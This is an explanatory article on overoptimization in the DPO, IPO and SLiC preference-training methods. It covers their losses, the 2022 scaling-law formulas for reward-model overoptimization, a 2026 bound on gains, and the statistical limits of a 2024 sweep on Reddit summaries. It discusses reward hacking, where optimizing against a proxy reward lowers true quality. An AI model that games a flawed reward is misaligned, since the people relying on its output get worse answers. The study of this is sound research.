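# Hump-shaped quality curves in DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the scaling-law formulas fitted to them

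## What DPO, IPO and SLiC optimise, and how their quality is measured

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) are direct alignment algorithms, which fine-tune a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. These algorithms are simpler than reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Omitting the reward model saves considerable computation, but both approaches suffer from overoptimization, in which training past some point makes the answers worse even though the training objective is still improving.

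Much of the research on this problem uses TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. Each prompt is a post, and the two answers are competing summaries of it. Training starts from a reference model, which developers have already fine-tuned on good summaries by supervised learning. They keep a frozen copy of it throughout training because the losses compare each answer's current probability with its probability at the start.

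### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

The older procedure looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the model π produces, r the reward, and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, and β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from this objective and used the fact that it has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

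π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last step brings in the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β times the margin

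Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

and the training data can now act on the language model directly, with no reward model in between.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the preferred summary a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −58, so it slightly favours the wrong summary. After training, the log-probabilities are −55 and −63. The preferred summary has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5, so Δ is 10. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, so with β = 0.1 it is 0.5 for the preferred summary and −0.5 for the rejected one.

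Any language model is optimal for its own implicit reward. In reinforcement learning, a flawed reward model does harm only to the extent that the language model learns to exploit it, and developers can limit this by stopping the language model's training early. Direct alignment algorithms have no separate stage of training against a reward model, so any error in the implicit reward is already an error in the language model.

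### Three losses in one form

DPO fits the Bradley–Terry probability to the data by maximum likelihood, which means minimising −log σ(βΔ) averaged over the pairs. Other functions of βΔ also favour a larger margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that a single template, the average of g(βΔ), covers all three methods:

- DPO: g = −log σ(βΔ)
- IPO: g = (βΔ − 1)²
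- SLiC: g = max(0, 1 − βΔ)

These are the logistic, squared and hinge losses of classical machine learning. Here the classifier predicts which of the two answers is better, and βΔ is its score. At β = 0.1 the losses take the following values.

| Margin Δ | βΔ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |

The slope of each loss matters more than its value, because the slope at a given margin determines how strongly training pushes on the pair. At Δ = 0 all three losses push the margin up. At Δ = 20 DPO still pushes it up, about a quarter as strongly as at Δ = 0, while SLiC has zero slope and no longer affects the pair. Only IPO reverses direction, pushing the margin down exactly as strongly as it pushed it up at Δ = 0.

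The same β does not restrain DPO, IPO and SLiC equally. Tang and colleagues expanded the losses around Δ = 0 and found that, to second order, DPO behaves like IPO with half the β. A DPO run at β = 0.1 therefore starts out as though its target margin were 20, while IPO's target at the same β is 10. The similarity breaks down as the margin grows, because DPO has no target margin. The expansion does not work for SLiC, whose loss has a kink.

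IPO's target margin is 1/β in the form above, but 1/(2β) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method and where τ stands for β. The half arises because that paper's loss includes each comparison twice, once in the order the judge chose, with a target of 1/β, and once in reverse, with a target of 0. The two squared errors combine into one around the midpoint. *BPO* (2024) and *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) also use 1/(2β), so a run at β = 0.1 in their notation aims at a margin of 5 and corresponds to β = 0.2 in the 1/β form. Both also omit the factor β² that (βΔ − 1)² carries. At β = 0.1, this omission makes the raw gradients a hundred times larger at the same distance from the target. Anyone who copies a value of β from one paper into another's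 code should check both the target and this factor.

The SLiC loss in these comparisons is also a simplified version of the original. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge to raw log-probabilities, with no reference model, and added a second term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to a set of target summaries. This term was meant to keep the model near its starting point without holding a second copy of the weights in memory. The later form, max(0, 1 − βΔ), drops that term and measures the margin relative to the reference model. Results for "SLiC" in the later experiments therefore apply to the hinge shape and are weak evidence about the 2023 method.

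### Why IPO might hold the model closer

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness they saw in DPO. When every judge prefers one answer to the other, the Bradley–Terry model can represent that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty. The optimal DPO model then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. The same problem can arise when people disagree, because the dataset may record only one or two verdicts. If 80% of people would prefer answer A, those verdicts may well be unanimous.

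The IPO paper illustrated this with toy problems that had three or four possible answers and no language model. When one answer beat all the others in the data, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every regularisation strength tested, and IPO did not. With two answers, a uniform reference model and one answer always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(1/(2β)), where β is the regularisation strength. This is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, so β does control how far the IPO model moves from the reference.

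Tang and colleagues accept the mechanism but doubt how much it matters, because preferences between real answers are almost never deterministic. Who is right depends on how a neural network treats thousands of pairs that each occur once. If it can fit every pair separately, each preference is in effect certain, and Azar and colleagues' concern is justified. If what it learns from one pair carries over to others, conflicting pairs will limit each other's effect, and DPO's margins should settle at finite values. Toy problems with a separate parameter for each answer cannot show which of these happens in a neural network.

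IPO has another weakness even when it works as designed. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not the distance of either one from the reference model. If the log-probabilities in the example above had moved from −60 and −58 to −75 and −83, instead of to −55 and −63, Δ would still be 10 and the IPO loss would still be zero, but the model would have shifted probability from both summaries to text that the dataset does not contain. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single solution assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can produce, and no preference dataset comes near covering all possible summaries. Their appendix gives a three-answer case in which one answer never appears in the data and infinitely many solutions are equally good.

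The argument for IPO therefore gives reason to expect less drift but does not guarantee it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still states that IPO resolves DPO's overoptimization, because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and IPO's preferences are bounded. The 2024 experiments on Reddit summaries support the weaker claim that IPO drifts less than DPO at a given β.

### Measuring drift and quality

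The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with the answers y drawn from π

To estimate the KL divergence, researchers sample answers from the trained model, compute the log-ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A KL of 25 nats means that the trained model's own answers are, on geometric average, e^25 times more probable under it than under the reference model. This ratio is so large because it covers a whole answer. Over a summary of 50 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), 25 nats is half a nat per token. Some authors, including Kruzhilov, report KL per token, and these figures must be multiplied by the answer length before they can be compared with totals.

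Most of the curves have d = √KL on the horizontal axis because researchers fit them with a formula that uses d, borrowed from 2022 work on reward models.

A run's KL budget is the amount of KL it may use or, more often, the amount it ends up using. None of the three losses caps or computes KL. Tang and colleagues showed that near the starting point the losses act as a penalty on squared drift, but this penalty applies to answers in the dataset, whereas a true KL penalty would apply to answers the current model writes. The two penalties can differ once the model has moved some distance.

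The implicit reward, averaged over the trained model's own answers, equals β times the KL by definition. In the older procedure, one can plot the reward model's score and the true quality against KL and see them diverge. In direct alignment, the average score is the KL multiplied by a constant, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods. One can still observe quality falling while the training loss also falls.

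Having people judge every model at every stage would cost too much, so experimenters use a gold judge from outside the training, usually GPT-4 or a large fixed reward model, and treat its verdicts as correct. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. Zhao and colleagues compared against a human-written summary, and their reference model began with a win rate of 45%. Tang and colleagues compared against the output of another trained model. A 50% win rate therefore means something different in each paper, and only the shapes of the curves can be compared between them.

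Gold judges also make errors. Zhao and colleagues' judge, a ranking model with 11 billion parameters, agreed with human raters on 73% of held-out pairs. In some of their runs the same model also chose the training pairs, and those runs scored about 86%, against 83% for training directly on human comparisons. Part of that gap may arise because one model both chose the training pairs and scored the results, although a separate test with human raters on 100 posts also strongly favoured a model from this group. Win rates are also subject to sampling error. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study used 256 prompts per evaluation, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and the two summaries in random order. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a dip of four or five points at a single setting is weak evidence of decline.

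### Reading a hump-shaped curve

A hump-shaped curve plots quality against drift, d. At d = 0 the trained model is the reference model, so the curve starts at the reference model's win rate. It rises while the model learns what judges like, peaks, and then falls, and this decline is called overoptimization.

In an early example with direct alignment algorithms, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with several losses, including the three above, and many values of β. They trained each model for 20,000 steps and tested it every 2,000 steps, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as gold judge. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and the peaks had similar heights at similar KL. In the DPO runs, the model trained with β = 0.01 moved quickly to large KL and its win rate suffered. With β = 100, the model stayed so near the reference model that it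 had trouble reaching the best win rate. A β of about 1 did best overall.

Published plots put any of these quantities on the horizontal axis. The experimenter chooses β before training and measures the final KL afterwards, so each run supplies one point on a plot against KL. A smaller β is supposed to allow more drift, so a plot against β runs in the opposite direction to a plot against drift. The best β also depends on the loss. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, it was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most others. β is an unreliable stand-in for final KL, because Kruzhilov found that final KL can rise and then fall as β grows.

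Training steps and fractions of an epoch (one full pass through the training data) measure progress within a single run. KL usually grows during training, so a win-rate peak early in training and one at moderate KL are often the same peak plotted on different axes. But a run with a large β can train for a long time without its win rate passing the peak.

Many plots mix these quantities. Tang and colleagues plotted checkpoints from all stages of training and all values of β against KL on one graph. For DPO, the segments from neighbouring values of β joined up smoothly, which supports treating KL as the common scale. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study plots results with only the models at the end of a single epoch, and again with four intermediate checkpoints added. They tried seven values of β, so without the intermediate checkpoints the curve for one loss and one model size has seven points.

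## The 2022 reward-model experiments that supplied the formula

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the formula that researchers later fitted to the win rates of direct alignment algorithms. Its experiments used the older approach, with a separate reward model, rather than DPO or any similar method. They measured how true quality changed as outputs were optimized more strongly for the reward model's scores.

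### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and they always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 to imitate the gold model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

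They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the procedure returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. At each stage they recorded the gold score, shifted so that the reference model averages 0 and scaled so that the gold scores have a variance of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

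To place best-of-n on a drift axis, they calculated its KL from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in the ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so the KL is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over such draws. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

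This is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

The calculation assumes that the n draws are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. The two are close when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much smaller than 1. Long answers usually satisfy this condition, but two-word answers may not. If the proxy's highest-ranked answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL for that prompt cannot exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. In such cases, the rightmost points of a best-of-n curve lie too far to the right.

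### The two formulas and their peaks

With R for the gold score and d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method:

- Reinforcement learning (the logarithmic form): R = d(a − b·log d)
- Best-of-n (the quadratic form): R = d(a − b·d)

Each curve has its own a and b. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises with drift and b how fast that gain erodes.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For the logarithmic form the slope is a − b − b·log d, so

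d* = exp(a/b − 1)

At the peak, a − b·log d* equals b, so the peak's height is b·d*. The curve returns to zero, the reference model's quality, when log d = a/b. This happens at e·d*, about 2.72 times the drift at the peak.

The quadratic form has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d* = a/(2b) with height a²/(4b) and returns to zero at 2d*. In the 2022 paper, the caption to a plot of predicted maximum scores gives the peak's position, a/(2b), instead of its height.

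With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the logarithmic form peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, a KL of 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score. It falls to zero at d = 7.39, a KL of about 55 nats. The quadratic form with the same a and b would peak at d = 1 with a height of 0.5, so coefficients fitted with one form can't be used in the other.

Dividing drift by d* and quality by its peak height removes a and b from both formulas. With x = d/d*, the logarithmic form becomes x(1 − log x) and the quadratic form becomes x(2 − x).

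| Drift as a multiple of d* | Logarithmic form | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 2.72 | 0 | −1.95 |

The two coefficients therefore set only the position and height of the peak, which together determine how steeply the curve declines afterward. If most of the runs in a dataset stopped before the peak, the fitted curve will still decline beyond them, even if no run went far enough to show a decline.

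The location of the peak in the logarithmic form is also sensitive to small errors in the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on a/b. Raising a/b from 2 to 2.2 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.0 nats of KL, an increase of 49%. In the quadratic form, the same 10% change raises the KL at the peak by 21%.

### What the fits got right

The best evidence for the quadratic form is a successful prediction by Gao and colleagues. They chose the form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new points followed the curve well. This increased the range of d by about a third, from 2.4 to 3.2, so it was a real test but not a distant extrapolation.

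The logarithmic form has weaker support. The 2022 researchers also fitted it to the low-KL part of the reinforcement-learning runs and compared its extrapolation with the rest, but they had chosen the form after experimenting with the full data. Later researchers applied the logarithmic form to DPO, IPO and SLiC, but the advance prediction supports the other formula.

For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. In the formulas above, a smaller b gives a later and higher peak. With a held at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. These regular trends make it possible to forecast the peak for a larger reward model from a fit on small ones.

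More training comparisons gave better gold scores, but a and b did not follow a clean pattern as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons did. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, started from a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its peak came at almost the same KL. The formulas describe only the gold score, and no simple form fitted the proxy's own scores well.

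The general pattern also appears with openly available models rather than OpenAI's private ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports similar trends with Pythia models, and with a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold judge. For best-of-n, the decline was hard to see at feasible values of n, so the researchers added noise to 25% of the training labels to make it visible. Overoptimization also increased during reinforcement learning against a proxy with 44 million parameters.

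Using a reward model as the gold judge probably understates overoptimization, because errors that the proxy and the gold judge share do not lower the gold score. In the conference version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold judge in size.

### The behaviour near zero drift

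The logarithmic form has an infinite slope at d = 0, because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks. This implies that quality improves at an unlimited rate with the first tiny step away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues say the form probably does not hold there, and they tried two replacements that start with a finite slope.

One replacement was d(a − b·log(1 + d)). It starts with slope a, but it extrapolated substantially worse to high KL. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. The other replacement was a power law, d(a − b·d^γ), which also needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, where the power law is nearly the logarithmic form, since (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches 0. The quadratic form is the same power law with γ = 1, so both published formulas are special cases of one family and differ in how quickly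 the penalty for drift grows.

They kept the logarithm because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives and had one fewer coefficient than the power law. They did not derive it from a theory of reward models. This matters most for runs that stay close to the reference model, where the formula is least reliable.

### Why KL is a poor common currency

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to the reward. Runs with a stronger penalty stopped moving away from the initial policy sooner. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, so they set it to zero in every other experiment. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

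The coefficient β in direct alignment losses comes from this penalty. If the result also held for these losses, runs with different β would follow the same curve of quality against KL and stop at different points. Tang and colleagues' DPO runs join smoothly, which is consistent with this.

The same KL can have different effects in different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and it also needed more KL before quality began to fall. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, with a KL that grows only like log n, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an earlier related post from OpenAI, describes this with the phrase "not all nats are equal". Some changes to a model raise its KL without affecting anything the reward model scores, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour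 a great deal while adding few nats.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Their curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n were closer together when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. The same change doesn't help with direct alignment algorithms, because their average implicit reward is just β times the KL. When one loss peaks at a higher KL than another, the difference may reflect how each loss moves the policy away from the reference model rather than how much optimisation it applied.

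### An upper limit on the gain

The 2022 formulas came from trying out curves. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from a simple model of the problem. They imagine a large stock of possible answers. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so σ measures how much answers differ in true quality. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, which stands for the overlap between prompts: the larger p is, the more a comparison made for one prompt helps with others. A dataset contains M comparisons, and the trained model may drift from the reference model by at most K nats on average. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a model, the average gain in gold reward is at most

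σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K follows from an inequality that holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]

To see why, we can multiply Q by exp(f) and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence of P from this new distribution is KL(P ‖ Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[exp(f)], which cannot be negative.

Now let P describe the trained model's choices and Q the reference model's, and let f be t·(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer, μ the average gold reward and t any positive number. The left side is t times the gain. The KL is at most K. The reference model chooses without knowing the rewards, so under Q the reward is normal and E_Q[exp(f)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

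gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ·√(K/2). Their sum is σ·√(2K).

Since √K is d, this limit is a straight line through the origin, √2·σ·d. It accounts for the roughly linear rise at the start of the 2022 curves. Mroueh (2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*) had already proved a limit proportional to √KL whenever the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit also confirms that the logarithmic form fails near zero drift, where its slope is infinite and it must rise above the line. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the logarithmic form exceeds the limit for all d below about 0.44, a KL of 0.19 nats.

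The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p were 0.01, the useful KL budget for 100,000 comparisons would be about 7.6 nats, and doubling the dataset would add only 0.7. In the model, a larger budget cannot raise the limit. But p is a stylised quantity, and there is no obvious way to measure it for real prompts, so the theory predicts how the useful budget grows with data but not its size in nats.

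Aouad and colleagues also showed that a suitable dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

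This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence for the exact form. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The gap was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies. The experiments also did not fine-tune any language model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and whether the results carry over to a model whose weights have changed remains untested.

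### The fall after the peak

The 2026 limit explains the rise in quality and a plateau, and it is compatible with a later fall but doesn't predict one. Under the theory, quality never falls if the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The trained model's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, and neither can go down as the budget widens, because a wider budget still permits every choice that a narrower one did. The fall must come from errors in how the proxy estimates gold reward from its data, which the theory doesn't model.

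Gao and colleagues made a similar point by assuming that the proxy score is the true quality (the gold score) plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. The gold score therefore keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score.

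They therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on examples where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They think noise accounts for part of the slope a, and failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of b. The decrease in b with larger proxies fits this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

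Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state this for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too general. For example, quality could be 1 for answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average quality of best-of-n then falls from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.01 at n = 10, rises to 0.69 at n = 3,000, and falls to almost 0 at n = 100,000. A single hump is guaranteed if quality itself rises to one peak and then falls along the proxy's ranking. That condition is plausible for a reward model that is reliable on ordinary answers and wrong about extreme ones, but it needs checking for each proxy, and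 the result does not cover models whose weights have changed in training.

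## The 2024 sweep of DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

Tang and colleagues had seen summary quality rise and then fall under every loss they tried. Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern while also varying model size. Their sweep had 63 training runs, one for each combination of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), seven values of β and three model sizes. They released the results in June 2024 and later presented them at NeurIPS.

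### How the runs worked

The sweep used three models from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the TL;DR summaries to make a reference model for that size. They then started 21 runs from each reference model, one for every combination of loss and β.

Each run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose steadily to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 150 updates, or about a fifth of the data. All 63 runs used the same learning rate. A run's final KL depends on how much the model changes in 720 updates at that rate, as well as on β.

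After training, each model summarised the 256 held-out test posts, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The two summaries appeared in random order because language model judges tend to favour one position.

The models sampled summaries at temperature 1.0, drawing each token in proportion to its probability. KL is an average over summaries sampled the same way, so the win rate and the KL describe the same behaviour. Many deployed systems use a lower temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens and might change the win rates.

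The KL estimates come from the same 256 posts, but error matters less on that axis. If the log-ratio had a standard deviation of 10 nats across summaries, its average over 256 summaries would have a standard error of 10/16, or about 0.6 nats. At a KL of 25 nats, an error of that size would change d from 5 to 5.06.

The direction of the KL is a bigger concern. One set of plots has the square root of the "forward KL" on its horizontal axis. In the usual convention, forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the KL in the training objective averages over the trained model's. The two nearly agree when the models are close but can differ widely as the models move apart. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two groups of answers and the trained model gives them 99% and 1%. The KL is 0.64 nats averaged over the trained model's answers and 1.61 averaged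 over the reference model's, because half of the reference model's answers come from the group that the trained model gives only 1%. Peaks plotted against forward KL therefore can't be compared directly with peaks plotted against the KL in the training objective.

### The curves for the three losses

The end-of-epoch results use only the final model from each run, which gives nine curves of seven points. For all three losses, the win rate rises with KL and then falls. Gao and colleagues found the same hump with separate reward models. DPO and SLiC produce similar curves. IPO ends the epoch with less KL than the other two at the same β, and with the 6.9B model its win rate shows little or no decline.

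The slopes of the losses may explain why DPO and SLiC end up close together. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying a loss by a constant changes the training very little. The important difference between the losses is therefore how they flatten as a pair's margin grows. The table gives the slope of each loss as a fraction of its slope at a margin of zero.

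| βΔ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | −0.5 | 0 |

SLiC pushes harder than DPO until βΔ reaches 1 and then stops, so the two can move the model similar distances over an epoch. IPO pushes less than DPO at every positive margin. This would explain IPO's lower KL, although the table describes margins on the training pairs and KL depends on the model's own outputs. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

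If this is right, IPO's lower KL at a given β follows largely from the algebra and is weak evidence about the quality of its answers. Tang and colleagues had already worked out that DPO initially behaves like IPO with half the β. A fairer comparison of the losses would compare win rates between runs with the same KL.

The flat IPO curve at 6.9B may mean that IPO protects quality, as Azar and colleagues intended. It may also be only the left-hand part of a hump, if the IPO runs stopped before reaching the KL at which quality begins to fall. The earlier sweep by Tang and colleagues favours the second reading, because their squared-loss runs declined past the peak like all the others. That evidence isn't decisive, since they used different models and a different judge. A direct test would train the 6.9B model with IPO for longer, or with a smaller β, until its KL matched that of a DPO run whose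 quality had clearly declined.

Even on the second reading, a developer who chooses β without much tuning is less likely to overshoot the peak with IPO than with DPO, at least for a single epoch at this learning rate. But DPO with a larger β would probably provide much of the same benefit.

### The effect of model size

The 1B model drifts furthest from its reference model, and its win rate begins to decline almost at once as KL grows. The 6.9B model's win rate declines less.

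In the 2022 experiments, a larger reward model delayed the peak in quality, but a larger language model did not. A direct alignment algorithm uses one network as both the reward model and the language model, and the effect of increasing its size looks more like that of a larger reward model in 2022. This makes sense if a larger network makes fewer errors about answers unlike those in its training data.

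But the sweep can't separate this from other effects of size. A larger Pythia model starts from a better reference model, so it has less room to improve and perhaps more room to get worse. KL measures drift from each model's own starting point, so 10 nats for the 1B model and 10 nats for the 6.9B model are distances from different reference models. All three sizes were also trained with the same learning rate, and the best rate often changes with size.

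The range of model sizes is also narrow. The largest model is about seven times the size of the smallest, whereas the reward models in the 2022 study differed by a factor of a thousand. Three sizes this close together can show the direction of the effect, but not whether the decline would start even later in a model with 70 billion parameters or whether the benefit of size levels off.

### How large a difference 256 prompts can show

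A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5 and n = 256 this is 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 6 points either side, and a measured win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate of 50%. A gap between two runs is subject to the sampling error of both, so it has to reach about 9 points before it clearly exceeds that error. The threshold is a little lower if both models summarised the same posts, because a post that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. For that case, the table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of verdicts.

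| Quantity | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One win rate | 3.1 | ±6.1 |
| Gap between two runs, different posts | 4.4 | ±8.7 |
| Gap between two runs, same posts | 3.7 | ±7.2 |
| Gap between two averages of seven runs | 1.7 | ±3.3 |
| Gap between two averages of nine runs | 1.5 | ±2.9 |

The last two rows are calculated as if all the runs were independent. An average of seven runs covers every β value for one loss and one model size, and an average of nine covers every loss and model size at one β.

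Looking for a peak makes the problem worse, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck. If all seven runs on a curve had the same true win rate, the highest measured win rate would still average about 4 points above the true one and about 8.5 points above the lowest. An interior peak is also weak evidence of a hump, because the highest of seven equally good runs would fall between the two ends five times out of seven.

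The evidence for a hump holds up despite sampling error because it doesn't depend on any single curve. If win rates at the smallest β values were 5 points lower than at middling ones, averaged over the nine combinations of loss and size, sampling error alone would be an unlikely cause. The same kind of averaging supports a general comparison between the 1B and 6.9B models. The position of the peak on any one curve is much less certain, because two neighbouring β values can easily swap ranks by win rate on a fresh set of 256 posts, which would also change the KL at the peak.

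The evidence that DPO and SLiC perform similarly is also weaker than it looks. At any single β, the sweep would probably miss a true gap of 5 points between them. Averaging over the seven values of β makes a gap of about 3 or 4 points detectable, so a large difference at a given model size is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

The flat IPO curve at 6.9B is even less certain. It is good evidence against a steep collapse but poor evidence against a mild decline. If the true win rate fell by 5 points between the peak and the smallest β, comparing two runs on different sets of 256 posts would detect the fall only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, Rafailov and colleagues would have needed about 1,570 posts per run, which would have raised the number of GPT-4 Turbo verdicts for the final models from about 16,000 to about 99,000.

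All of these figures account only for the choice of posts and the randomness of a model's sampling, not for differences between training runs, such as the order in which a model sees the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did not repeat any configuration with a second random seed, and they reported no error bars. In their NeurIPS paper checklist, they explained that they had limited computing power and money and used them to cover more configurations. That was sensible for establishing a general pattern, since 63 different runs show more about the shape of the curves than 21 runs repeated three times. But it weakens claims about any single curve, because one unlucky run can create or hide a dip.

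### A second model and dataset

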